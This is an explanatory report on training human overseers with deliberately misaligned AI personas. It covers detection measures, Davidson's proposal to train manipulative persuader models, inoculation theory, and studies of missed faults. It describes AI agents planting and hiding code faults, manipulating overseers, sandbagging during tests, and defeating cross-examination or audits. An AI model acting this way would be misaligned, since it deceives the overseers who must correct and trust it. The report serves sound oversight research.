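# Training human overseers against deliberately misaligned AI personas

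## What the training is and how its success would be measured

Training against misaligned personas is a proposed way to prepare overseers, the people whose job is to watch an AI system's behaviour and step in when it goes wrong. Most overseers seldom meet a model that is trying to mislead them, or at least seldom find out that they have, so they get little practice at noticing. The training would provide that practice using an AI model that has been instructed or trained to play a misaligned persona, a character that deliberately misbehaves. The persona may deceive or manipulate the overseer, or hide poor work. No known study has trained professional overseers this way and then tested them on real misaligned behaviour, so most of the evidence comes from neighbouring fields.

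In one possible session, an operator at a payments company reviews a change to how the company calculates refunds. A coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs software on its own) made the change and reports that every test passes. The operator knows that the agent has secret instructions to plant and hide a fault in some of the day's sessions, but not whether this is one of them. The operator reads the code, puts one refund through by hand, and asks the agent why it changed the rounding rule. The agent gives a fluent answer, and the operator must then approve the change or stop it. Afterwards, the trainer reveals whether there was a fault. The operator may have missed one in partial refunds, which they never tested, or may have stopped a sound change and wasted a morning's work.

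Much of the setup this training needs already exists. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) gave 36 people Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct on some tasks, had a silent defect that passed the automatic checks on others, and had a defect that made the checks fail on the rest. The study measured oversight but did not try to teach it. A training version would keep this mix of tasks, instruct the agent to conceal the defects, and add the reveal after each decision.

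The idea is modeled on the standardized patient, a person who portrays the same patient in the same way to every medical student. The student can misjudge the case without hurting anyone, and the examiner knows the right answer. A good score with a standardized patient doesn't by itself show that a student will do good work with real patients, and the same will be true of overseers' scores with personas.

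### What an overseer has to do

The working definition of human oversight comes from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026). Oversight is a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law call for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harms less likely and less severe. Because oversight is deliberate, an organisation has to assign people to the role and train them for it.

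This definition covers three different jobs. A red-teamer tries to provoke bad behaviour, usually before release, by inventing prompts and situations in which a model might misbehave. A moderator judges transcripts of finished conversations and cannot ask the model a follow-up question. An operator approves or stops an agent's actions as it works, often close to a deadline. Each job would need different practice material. A red-teamer would practise on a persona that behaves well until somebody applies the right pressure. A moderator would practise on a set of finished transcripts, only some of which come from misaligned personas. An operator needs the live session described above.

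Not everyone would count all three as overseers. In *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025), the seminar report that preceded the definition, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg distinguishes approving AI output from monitoring a process with the option to intervene. She also points out that the European Union's AI Act uses a narrower concept of oversight, limited to people who can stop or override a system while it is in use. An operator fits this concept, but a red-teamer working before release does not, and a moderator reading yesterday's transcripts probably does not. The wider definition from Gaube and colleagues suits this report better because it includes flagging a case, escalating it and retraining the model as interventions, and moderators and red-teamers set these in motion.

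Their framework also helps show what training could improve. Under it, monitoring succeeds only if the relevant cues are available and the overseer detects them and interprets them correctly. Practice with personas might improve detection and interpretation, but it can't help an operator whose screen hides the relevant log. Intervention likewise depends partly on skill and willingness, which a trainer can work on, and partly on authority, time and a feasible way of stopping the system, which only the employer can supply. A trained overseer may therefore still fail at work for reasons that training could not have addressed.

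### Recognizing manipulation and resisting it

Recognizing manipulation and resisting it are separate outcomes. A person can notice that a system is steering them and go along with it anyway, or refuse without identifying what was wrong. Recent experiments with ordinary users have found each outcome without the other.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 people chose an e-book to receive. A fifth of the catalogue was secretly sponsored. When a chatbot had instructions to push the sponsored titles, 61.2% of its users picked one. Another group was warned in advance and saw "Sponsored" labels on the promoted books. Their score for detecting the steering, which reflects how accurately people identified the promoted titles, was 35.1%, compared with 17.9% without the warning and labels. However, 55.5%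 of them still chose a sponsored book, and the difference from 61.2% was not statistically significant. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for a shopping assistant built on GPT-4. About 61% of participants noticed that it was steering them. It still shifted their choices, though less than it shifted the choices of those who didn't notice.

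*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), a study of 150 people, found the opposite pattern. Its chatbot used manipulative tactics, such as flattery and favouritism towards a brand, in conversations about a trip and a work presentation. Participants could flag any message they thought was manipulative, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. One group saw a short on-screen warning whenever a separate program detected such a tactic. That group accepted 53.7% of the steered suggestions, compared with 71.7% in the group without help, but did not flag significantly more messages. Participants briefed before the conversation flagged the most, but did not accept significantly fewer steered suggestions. With thirty people in each group, the study could have missed modest effects, so the lack of a significant difference in flagging is only weak evidence that there was none.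 The warning group's lower acceptance rate remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

How much of this carries over to professionals is debatable. A shopper who notices the sales pitch may still want the book, whereas an operator who notices a concealed fault and approves the code has clearly made a mistake and knows it. Operators should therefore be more likely to act on what they notice, though a deadline or a persuasive agent could make them less so. Every session should record both how suspicious the operator was and whether they approved the work, because an exercise that measures only suspicion could certify people who notice the deception and approve the work anyway.

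### Hits, false alarms and d′

If an operator stops more bad work after a course of such sessions, that alone doesn't show that the training succeeded, because the operator may now be stopping more good work as well.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, separates the two possibilities. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people checking AI outputs for inaccuracy and unfairness. The theory uses the hit rate, which is the share of bad cases that the overseer flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless cases that the overseer flags. It assumes that each case leaves an impression of how wrong it looks, and that the overseer flags any case that looks worse than a threshold called the criterion. Bad cases look worse on average, but the impressions left by bad and harmless cases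 overlap, so lowering the criterion raises both rates. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains that raising the hit rate while lowering the false-alarm rate requires reducing the overlap.

Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average bad case and the average harmless one, in units of standard deviation:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

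The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(10%) is about −1.28 and z(70%) is about 0.52. A d′ of zero means the overseer cannot tell bad cases from harmless ones. Another measure, c, gives the criterion, which is the overseer's threshold for flagging. It equals minus half the sum of the same two z values, and a lower c means the overseer flags more readily.

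Take an operator who reviews a hundred bad cases and a hundred harmless ones before the training, and as many again afterwards.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 50% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 24% |
| Correct decisions overall | 70% | 73% |
| Hit rate minus false-alarm rate | 40 points | 46 points |
| Criterion c | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Discrimination d′ | 1.28 | 1.23 |

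The trainee catches twenty more faults in every hundred, but only because the criterion has moved. They are more willing to report a fault and no better at telling faulty cases from sound ones, so d′ has not risen. (Its small fall is well within sampling error, since the standard error of a d′ in this range is about 0.2 with a hundred cases of each kind.) Overall accuracy still goes up, and so does the gap between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, which looks like a reasonable correction for guessing.

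Every training result must include harmless cases. Without them, neither the false-alarm rate nor d′ can be calculated, and a trainee who stops everything gets a perfect score. A trainee who finds a planted fault at every reveal also learns that the answer is always "stop", which is true only in that setting. The harmless cases have to resemble the bad ones, too. If the sound code is short and tidy while the sabotaged code is long and strange, a trainee can get a high d′ just by telling long code from short.

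Something similar to the worked example has happened with real training. *Bad News* and *Go Viral!* are browser games meant to "inoculate" players against misinformation by exposing them to weakened examples of its tricks. Earlier studies had judged the games by comparing average ratings of news items. In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed five of these studies. They found that, where the true and fake items were comparable, players had become more likely to call any item false but no better at telling which ones were. Higham has also shown that a common "discernment" score, the difference between the average ratings of true and fake items, can rise even when discrimination has not improved.

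The games may be more effective than the earlier analysis suggests. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making people generally more sceptical. This larger analysis should count for more on whether inoculation can work, though the earlier one better illustrates what average ratings can hide.

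The same measurement problem appears in an extreme form when AI models check other AI models. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models audit recommendations, some with a planted error, and varied how much detail each recommendation gave about how it had been checked. The models caught at least 99% of the errors at every level of detail, but the most susceptible model's rate of wrongly rejecting correct work rose from 58% to 96% as the detail increased. These figures don't predict how human overseers would perform, but hit rates alone would also miss such a change in people. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out that two groups of people working with AI assistance can perform equally well overall while applying different thresholds to the evidence.

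Is more suspicion such a bad result? The AI Act requires measures to make overseers aware of automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) raises the possibility that the correction could harden into a bias against sound AI outputs, and allows that the law may prefer errors in that direction. Whether an employer should prefer them depends on the stakes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formula for the best threshold, here in the terms of oversight:

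β* = [P(harmless) ÷ P(bad)] × [(value of a correct approval + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

β* is how many times likelier the evidence must be in a bad case than in a harmless one before flagging pays. If one case in a hundred is bad, the first bracket is 99, and only a very costly miss can bring the threshold down again. In a thousand such cases, the operator in the table would catch two more faults after training and stop about 139 more pieces of sound work. That is a good trade if a missed fault does as much damage as seventy needless stops. For refunds it might. But nobody needs a persona to get this effect. Stanislaw and Todorov cite research in which the wording of the instructions on reasonable doubt changed jurors' willingness to convict and left their ability to tell guilty from innocent defendants where it was. If greater suspicion is all an employer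 wants, a memo may do. The case for expensive practice rests on raising d′.

The formula for d′ assumes that both sets of impressions follow bell curves of equal width. Approve-or-stop decisions alone cannot show whether they do, but graded answers can, so operators should rate their suspicion on a scale before deciding. These ratings also provide the separate record of recognition. Operators should name the fault as well. Chen and colleagues checked whether each rejection cited the requirement that the recommendation had violated, which distinguishes detecting the fault from rejecting a faulty recommendation by luck.

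Small numbers of cases are a harder problem. A trainee who catches all five planted faults has a hit rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* uses the standard correction, which adds half a case to the hits and one to the total, giving 5.5 out of 6, or 92%, and does the same with the false alarms. This allows d′ to be calculated, but even with twenty bad cases and twenty harmless ones, its standard error for the operator in the table would be nearly 0.5. An afternoon's sessions therefore could not show whether that one person had improved, and a trial would have to pool the results of many trainees.

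## The case for practising against manipulative AI, and the objections

Two ideas suggest that practising against a manipulative model could raise an overseer's d′ as well as their suspicion. Tom Davidson (2022) proposed in *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?* that AI developers deliberately train models to manipulate people, so that overseers can learn the tricks before a deployed model uses them. Inoculation theory, which psychologists developed in the early 1960s, offers a reason why facing a weak attack might prepare someone for a strong one. Neither idea was about training courses for professional overseers, and both are somewhat less convincing when applied to such courses.

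### Davidson's proposal

Developers commonly train a model by rewarding the answers that human raters approve of, so a rater who falls for manipulative answers teaches the model to give more of them. A model might also escape human control by persuading people to help it. Davidson wanted to prepare for both dangers with a four-step process, roughly as a software company looks for security holes in its own systems and patches them.

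1. Developers choose statements whose truth they already know and train a "persuader" model to convince people of them, the false ones as well as the true ones. The persuader earns a reward whenever someone believes it, so it will learn to manipulate if manipulation works. All this happens in a secure environment.
2. An "analyser" model goes through the conversations and picks out the techniques that worked. It has to describe each one clearly enough that a person, given time and some help from simpler models, can decide whether a piece of text contains it.
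3. Developers train small "detector" models to recognize the techniques, and teach human overseers about the most dangerous ones. People check random samples of what the detectors flag.
4. The persuader tries again, this time on people who have a detector's help, which pushes it towards techniques that nobody has catalogued. The cycle repeats until the persuader stops finding new ones, and begins again with each new generation of models.

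Developers keep the persuader private and release an ordinary version of the same model, along with a detector that can already detect the persuader's techniques. To get past the detector, the released model would have to come up with a trick that the persuader missed, even though training rewarded the persuader for finding tricks.

The choice of statements affects which tricks the exercise can reveal. In the easy version, paid online workers judge claims about science or history, which might expose general tricks but would miss those specific to a job. Davidson preferred a harder version, in which the AI's actual overseers judge statements like those they see at work, such as an explanation of why an agent wrote code in a certain way. Ideally they would do this in their normal workflow, without knowing that deception had become more likely. Developers could find suitable statements by investigating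 a random sample of disputed AI claims in depth and keeping those where the truth became clear.

Overseers would also learn from the conversations how much weight to give each technique. In Davidson's example, a detector reports that, in contexts like this one, a deceptive AI is three times as likely as a truthful one to use a given technique. If one case in a hundred involves deception, seeing the technique raises the odds of deception from 1:99 to 3:99, a probability of about 3%. Three such signs together would raise it to about 21% if they were independent, which is a generous assumption. An overseer who spots a known technique therefore has a reason to check further, but seldom enough evidence to stop the work.

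Davidson calls a persuasion technique symmetric if it works almost as well for falsehoods as for truths, and asymmetric if, like deductive reasoning, it works much better for truths. The distinction is useful to trainers because they can measure it. If a confident tone increases trust in faulty code as much as in sound code, trainees should learn to give it no weight, whether or not anyone would call it manipulative.

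The proposal relies mostly on detectors and gives only a few lines to training people. In a separate comment on red-teaming, Davidson expressed more interest in having AIs do as much as possible of the work of evaluating and improving oversight. A course built on personas would use the proposal's persuader and catalogue of techniques, with a person in the role the proposal mostly gives to a detector. People learn more slowly than detectors, and they forget. But someone still has to decide what to do when a detector flags something, and an operator who has never seen the technique in use may not know how to interpret the flag.

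The argument rests on some strong assumptions, most of which Davidson acknowledged. One is that the tricks that work in testing resemble those a model would use in deployment, but a lie about code in a new programming language may depend on details of that language. The argument also assumes that people can understand the tricks and that the manipulation is visible in what the model writes. A manipulative model could undermine a group by never saying anything good about it. Each conversation might look innocent, so a moderator would notice only by comparing many of them.

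The persuader also has to use its best techniques. If it is misaligned and knows what the exercise is for, it may hold them back, a behaviour researchers call sandbagging. Davidson has described the same problem in software security, where a model could leave a vulnerability unreported during testing so that nobody patches it, then exploit it after deployment. A persona following a trainer's instructions has less reason to hold back if the underlying model has no aims of its own, but it is hard to verify that a model has none.

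Davidson thought the method might let people supervise AIs trained with a hundred times more effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) than they otherwise could, but probably not AIs vastly more intelligent than any human. The hundredfold figure is a guess, with no calculation to support it.

### What inoculation theory adds

William McGuire, the psychologist who founded inoculation theory, thought that people protect their beliefs mainly by avoiding arguments against them. Someone who has never heard an argument against brushing their teeth is very sure that it is a good idea but has no practice defending it. *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (McGuire, 1961) compared such a person to someone raised in a germ-free environment. An operator whose coding agent has seemed honest for a year may be in a similar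 position.

The remedy has two parts, which Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023), in *Sixty Years Later*, call threat and refutational pre-emption. Threat is the realization that a belief is open to attack, which can come from an explicit warning or an unexpected counterargument. Refutational pre-emption means encountering weak counterarguments along with their answers. Threat motivates people to build a defence, and refutational pre-emption gives them some of the arguments they need.

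McGuire tested this on 168 students, using health advice that nearly everybody accepted, such as seeing a doctor once a year. With no attack, belief averaged 12.44 on a 15-point scale. A strong written attack lowered it to 9.94. Among students who had read only a refutation of the arguments in the attack, belief averaged 12.16, but when the attack used different arguments, it fell to 9.96, about the same as with no refutation. When students had read both a refutation and some arguments in favour of the belief, the new arguments lowered it only to about 11.25.

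In two earlier experiments, days passed between the refutation and the attack, and the refutation alone did protect against new arguments. McGuire suspected that people need time to find support for a belief they have just learned is vulnerable, and that the urge to look for it later fades. If something similar holds for overseers, a course should teach what sound work looks like as well as the tricks, and a test on the same afternoon could understate how well trainees will cope with new tricks. Applying an experiment about annual check-ups to overseers is a big stretch, but both ideas are easy to try.

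A persona session would reproduce much of this treatment. Operators know that some sessions contain a hidden fault, which serves as a warning, and an operator who learns at the reveal that they approved a broken refund rule has felt the threat directly. The attack is weak because no customer loses money and the trainer knows what the fault is. In the debriefing, the trainer provides the refutation by going through the agent's explanation and showing where it was false.

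Live practice may not work better than reading about the same tricks. Fransen and colleagues note that McGuire's first inoculation experiment had people either write or read the defences, and the results were the same. Inoculation theory therefore supports exposing overseers to attacks and answers, but this early evidence gives no reason to pay for a live persona instead of using a handout.

A deeper mismatch is that inoculation protects a belief someone already holds, whereas an operator shouldn't hold a firm belief about whether today's code is sound and should be ready to change their mind in either direction. Fransen and colleagues repeated the first experiment with 679 students and largely confirmed its result. After the attack, belief fell by 1.40 points among inoculated students and 2.22 among untreated ones. But they argue that teaching people to recognize manipulation techniques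 "clearly is a different process", since it doesn't strengthen any particular belief, and that people who know information is misleading may still be influenced by it. The shopping experiments in the previous section showed much the same thing.

The theory fits best where the overseer already has a rule to defend. An operator may believe that nobody should approve payment code without running it, and may never have heard anyone argue otherwise. An agent that urges approval because a deadline is an hour away is attacking that belief, and a training session could let the operator hear the argument and practise answering it. McGuire, however, thought it risky to extend the findings from written messages to attacks by friends or by an authority figure in the room, and an agent that answers back differs from all of these. Later trials with chatbots are better evidence about such agents.

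### When nobody can certify the right answer

The proposal needs statements that people know to be true or false. In the comments on it, Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI risk, asked whether it would work for philosophy, which has few such statements and no settled view of which arguments are good and which are manipulative. Some deceptive tactics might be specific to philosophy. Training on other subjects would not reveal them, and nobody could train on philosophy directly.

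A commenter in the thread accepted much of this. On questions where reality gives no feedback, they said, people usually get help from AI by having it imitate human reasoning. One of the few plausible ways to do better is to find habits of thought that work where feedback exists and apply them to these questions. Noticing how an argument can mislead would be one such habit. Dai thought this might help, but that philosophical reasoning might partly involve a different kind of thinking, which practice on factual questions would not capture.

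The objection hardly matters for the operator in the refund example, because the code either pays the right amount or doesn't. It is more serious for a moderator who has to decide whether a chatbot manipulated someone in a conversation about religion or having children. It also affects one of the proposal's intended uses. Davidson worried that a chatbot might nudge staff at AI companies towards believing that current safety techniques are sufficient, and listed evaluations of alignment proposals among the statements to practise on. Experts disagree about many such evaluations, so a trainer who marks one side as the manipulated answer may be teaching their own opinion.

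A different definition of manipulation might avoid part of the problem. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, counts a statement as manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. On this account, a trainer doesn't need to know the correct answer to a philosophical question, only what people would choose in better circumstances. A trainer could try to approximate those circumstances by giving a comparison group plenty of time and the best arguments on each side. The trainer could then check whether the persona had pulled trainees away from that group's choices. But the group might share a prejudice, and on many questions it would split. Such cases are better suited to discussion than to a scored test, because hit rates and false-alarm rates are meaningless without an agreed answer.

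### The risk of teaching people to manipulate

Davidson described the search for new techniques as "gain of function" research, the term for work that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Some commenters saw the comparison as a reason to stop. If the search finds tricks that work on almost everybody and don't take superhuman intelligence to use, criminals and autocrats will be able to use them too. Teaching people to resist a trick usually means showing them the trick, and nobody knows whether resisting it would be easier to learn than using it. One commenter noted how hard the results had been to obtain, but suggested that it might be best to destroy them.

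Commenters in the thread also gave some reasons to worry less. One argued that humans have probably been deceiving one another, and learning to resist, for as long as they have had complex language. Any trick that still works spectacularly well may therefore require superhuman ability, which would make it of little use to a human fraudster. Another commenter said that somebody might develop the technology anyway because deception at scale is so useful, and suggested checking whether the research would produce techniques that otherwise wouldn't exist. Davidson listed a leak before the defences were ready as one of the proposal's downsides.

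How far this applies to a training course depends on what the persona does. Bad contractors already use flattery, false urgency and claims that every test has passed, so a course that uses these tactics reveals very little. A course built on newly discovered techniques could do real harm if its materials leaked, and would need the kind of controls discussed later. But overseers would also need the most help with those techniques. A sensible course would start with the familiar ones and add a new one only when there is evidence that models use it and that training helps people resist it.

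### Personas that fall behind the models

A course limited to familiar techniques may go out of date. Suppose the model behind the persona cannot produce a good reason for changing the rounding rule and gives a vague answer whenever an operator asks. Operators learn that vague answers go with faults, which is true of this persona. If a stronger agent then gives a specific but false answer, a trained operator listening for vagueness may approve the code more readily than an untrained colleague would, which would make the training harmful in the case that matters most.

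Models may also become more persuasive without anyone intending it. Anthropic reported that it had not explicitly trained its Mythos Preview model to hack, and that this ability emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Vincent Ginis, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, argues that the same applies to persuasion, because every gain in language and reasoning helps a model understand and influence people. He notes that even GPT-4, a much older model, changed more minds in debate than human opponents did. Ginis is reasoning by analogy, but if the analogy is even roughly right, each major release could make last year's personas less representative of current models.

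Davidson's answer was to repeat the process with every generation of models, using the newest one as the persuader. This should work better for detectors than for people. A developer can retrain a detector without taking anyone away from their job, whereas new sessions for operators take weeks to design and schedule. According to the proposal, a cautious company with a three-month lead might not have time for experiments on people. Most employers of overseers also do not build models, so the payments company would depend on the developer to supply a persuader based on the newest model.

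Trainers can reduce the problem by teaching checks that depend less on how a lie sounds. One candidate is a form of cross-examination that Davidson described for coding agents. Suppose an agent says it changed a rounding rule to match a new currency format, but the operator suspects it wanted to plant a fault. The operator takes two copies of the agent from just before the change and gives them the same task in altered code. In the first copy's code, the new rule would do no harm. In the second copy's code, the new rule would still cause the fault, but the new currency format doesn't exist. The stated reason was probably false if the first copy doesn't make the change or if the second copy does. An agent could defeat the test by following a consistent policy that it expects to introduce some unnoticed faults eventually, but that is much harder than planting a fault when a chance comes up.

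Operators could practise this with a fairly weak persona and still use it on a stronger agent, but only if their software lets them copy the agent and rerun it. Training cannot give them that capability.

### Redesigning oversight instead

The rival view is that employers and AI companies should put their effort into the system around the overseer. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), written for the research institute Data & Society, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents. It argues that effective overseers need to know enough about what a system can do, see enough of its actions, have meaningful control over its behaviour and intervene in time. A confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done, so AI companies tend to concentrate on intervention. This leaves users able to pause an agent without knowing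 when they should.

In one of the laboratory's tests, agents had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to calculate an average for each fly and then average those. One agent used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the true average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its result. Such a review can take a long time. Passi and Singh cite a study in which a system of five agents exchanged 90 messages, containing 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Reading those messages would take about half an hour at an ordinary speed.

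Their remedy is to show the overseer fewer and better cues. When an agent had to classify a fly's leg movements, the lead researcher first looked at a plot of the left and right legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. If they didn't, something had gone wrong and there was no point in reading further. The plot would not catch every error, because an agent that miscounted by one video frame could attach every label to the wrong moment and the plot would still look normal.

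Passi and Singh also warn that overseers can become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. A training certificate could add to this danger, because after a serious fault an employer could point out that the operator had passed the course and say less about the unreadable log.

This is a strong argument against training people instead of fixing their tools. But the laboratory was studying agents that took shortcuts or made mistakes, and nothing in the cases suggests that an agent tried to mislead the scientists. Some remedies may work less well against an agent that does. For example, Passi and Singh recommend letting users click on part of an output to see the steps and reasoning behind it, but a deceptive agent could use that explanation to mislead them further. They acknowledge that a model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong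 or deceptive, and say that builders should not leave auditing to the agent. If the agent is misaligned, the record of its steps would have to come from software it cannot edit.

The little direct evidence available leans towards redesign. In a small study by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, live warnings significantly reduced acceptance of steered suggestions, while the briefing did not. However, a briefing involves much less training than repeated practice with feedback.

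Random audits are another change that requires little vigilance from overseers. Davidson suggested thoroughly investigating a random sample of 100 disputed cases. If a model manipulates people in 1% of such cases, the sample has a 63% chance of including at least one instance, but if the rate is 0.1%, the chance is only about 10%. Audits can therefore expose frequent manipulation, but they would probably miss a model that misbehaves only when the stakes are high, so the person on duty would have to notice it.

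Employers can combine the two approaches. Passi and Singh themselves ask for dedicated time, training and staffing, along with the authority to halt an agent or revoke its credentials. Davidson noted that exposing people to a persuader also tests whether they can withstand it, and the same exercise could test their tools. If most trained operators miss the same fault in partial refunds, the screen is a more likely cause than the operators. A company could split its operators into four groups, with the old screen or a redesigned one, and with or without persona training, then compare d′ on faults that none of them had seen. That would show how much each measure adds, and whether training still helps once the screen is better.

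## Experiments on what untrained overseers miss

A useful course for overseers would target the mistakes that people make without training. No known experiment has measured those mistakes in professional overseers facing a deceptive model, but researchers have studied programmers, teachers and members of the public who had to judge an AI's work or advice. Most of these people checked what they were given but often missed faults, either because their checks could not have revealed the faults or because they gave too much weight to what the AI had already said.

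### Checks that could not reveal the fault

The coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues gives the most detailed account of how checking fails. Each of the 36 programmers did two rounds of three tasks. In each round, one solution was correct, one had a silent fault and one failed visibly. The solutions with silent faults passed the automatic checks, but the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. Before handing over the code, participants could read it, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

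They fixed the silent fault in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. The researchers traced how far each attempt got.

| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the fault but did not recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the fault but did not fix it | 4 |
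| Fixed the fault | 28 |

One task was much like the refund example. The agent had to add up each member's charges, and its faulty code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal the fault, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Nine of 12 participants fixed this fault, the best result on any task. Only one in 12 fixed the fault in the hardest task, where the code merged two classes in the same room if one ended exactly when the next began.

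Telling people to check more would probably do little, since they went beyond the automatic checks in 65 of the 71 tasks. They lacked a test aimed at a possible fault in the particular task. One successful participant noticed that the supplied example never mixed capital and small letters, although the requirements said that capitals shouldn't matter, so they tried mixing them and the code failed. Others asked the agent to handle the unusual cases or to write the tests itself, which would be a poor defence against an agent that had planted the fault.

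Programming skill seemed to help. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so employers can't assume that the heaviest users of coding agents will be the best at overseeing them.

### Misplaced confidence and a better second round

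Participants seldom knew when they had missed something. After each task, they rated how confident they were that the code met every requirement. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they chose 4 or 5 out of 5. First-round confidence averaged 4.30 when they had fixed the silent fault and 4.12 when they had not, so an employer could hardly use these ratings to decide which approvals to recheck.

Ratings of thoroughness were more informative, at least when comparing the same person's ratings across tasks. Sixteen participants fixed one silent fault and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they succeeded. Successful attempts also took longer (10.8 minutes versus 5.8), though participants presumably spent some of the extra time repairing the code.

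Of the experiments in this section, this one comes closest to persona training. After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had done. In the second, they fixed 51.4% of the silent faults, up from 27.8%. They checked no more often than before, but they recognized the fault in 54.3% of tasks, up from 30.6%. Their average confidence on these tasks fell only slightly, from 4.17 to 4.09.

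It is hard to tell how much the feedback contributed because every participant saw their results, leaving no comparison group to show how much people improve just by getting used to the tasks and software. One participant said that failing a task "made me think there might be a trap in the questions", which sounds more like suspicion than skill. Participants couldn't have repaired code through suspicion alone, so they must also have found more of the faults. But the paper gives no false-alarm rate, so the improvement may not mean a higher d′.

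### The task after a visible failure

The experiment also offers weak evidence that a visible failure makes people more alert, but only briefly. When the silent fault came in the next task, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11 (9.1%). The difference was barely statistically significant (p = .046) in a test that accounted for each person contributing more than one task.

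That is thin evidence. The 9.1% comes from six people, so a couple of weak programmers could account for much of it. The two groups also had different tasks, some far harder than others, and a group with harder faults would look less vigilant even if it were equally alert. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for each task's average difficulty, but they name only two tasks that both groups were given.

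The counts don't quite agree either. The paper reports that participants fixed 40% of the 35 silent faults that followed a visible failure, which would be 14, but the two groups add up to 13. The lower figure is based on only 11 cases, so one more success would double it to 18%.

The rise in alertness also looks smaller when compared with the remaining tasks. When the silent fault came before the visible failure in a round, participants fixed 39%, not far below 50%, so most of the contrast comes from how badly six people did after a correct task. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it is real, a training session with a fault in every second or third case would keep trainees unusually alert and overstate how well they would do after a long run of correct work.

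### Seeing the AI's answer first

Researching a question online can make people more confident in a wrong answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 questions over several weeks. Each question had two possible answers and concerned contract law, evidence law, surgery or Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated which answer was right. They then read GPT-4's answer, revised their estimate, researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. GPT-4 scored 75%. Participants knew that it was right most of the time but not always.

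When GPT-4 was wrong, participants became more confident in its answer after reading it, and more confident still after their research. One reported finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer" and concluded that the AI must be correct. The research helped somewhat, since confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. But participants working without further help got 74% right, about the same as if they had accepted every GPT-4 answer.

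The other half of the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. They got 73% right, which was not significantly different. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. In an earlier experiment, 192 people chatted with GPT-3.5 about similar questions. Those with no other help scored 69%, below the 75% that the model scored alone.

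These people were working outside their own fields, so ignorance could explain much of the result. The right answer was much easier to find in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), where 1,339 teachers in Greece each reviewed one piece of student work. They could work out the fair grade from a checklist that showed which of the student's five answers were correct. The work already had a grade of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI system, but it deserved an 8 in half the cases and a 2 in the others.

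When the work deserved an 8, teachers' own grades were off by an average of 1.38 points if the 5 was labelled as a colleague's grade and 1.58 if it was labelled as an AI's. Adjusted for the teachers' backgrounds, subjects and counties, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22% of the error under the colleague label. When the work deserved a 2, the label made no significant difference.

The AI label added some error, but most of the error occurred without it. Teachers who believed a colleague had given the grade still fell well short of the fair one, on a task that needed only simple arithmetic. Some of this may be anchoring, the pull of a number someone has already seen, but the experiment couldn't measure that because it had no group without a suggested grade. A course that taught people only to distrust AI would not correct this larger error.

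Goulas et al. suggest that teachers let the AI's harsh grade stand because harshness made it seem competent. This explanation is uncertain because teachers rated the grader's ability only after choosing their own grade, so they may have chosen their ratings partly to justify that grade. They also rated the AI as less able than the colleague, whether its grade was harsh or lenient.

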